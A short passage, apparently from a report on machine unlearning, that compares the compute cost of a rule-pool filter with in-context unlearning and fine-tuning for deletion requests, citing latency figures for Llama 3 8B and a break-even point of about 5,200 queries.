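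The compute a rule pool uses also depends on how many questions users ask. In ICCU's tests with Llama 3 8B, checking an ordinary question took about 45 milliseconds, and checking a hazardous one took 116 to 204. Muresanu and colleagues studied a system that learns from examples in its prompt. On one task, using two examples took less compute than fine-tuning as long as users asked fewer than about 5,200 questions per deletion request. A busy chatbot would soon pass that number, but the break-even point would be far higher if the alternative were to retrain a large model from scratch.
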